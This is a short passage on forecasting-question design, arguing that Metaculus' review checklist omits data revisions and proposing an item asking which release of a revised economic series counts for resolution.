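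The checklist has no item on vintages, revisions, rounding or changes of definition. Metaculus' longer guidelines include advice on edge cases and on sources that stop publishing, but nothing on revisions. The omission is understandable because the site has questions on elections, rocket launches and many other subjects where the figures rarely change afterwards. But a question about an economic statistic can therefore pass review and still have two defensible answers.

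The checklist includes one item for a specific kind of data, on whether questions about prices or currencies adjust for inflation. A similar item could be "If the source revises its figures, which release counts, and how often would past revisions have changed the answer?" A writer can answer the first half in a sentence. The second half requires testing the question against past releases, which is quick if ALFRED has the series and much slower if the writer has to collect old releases by hand.
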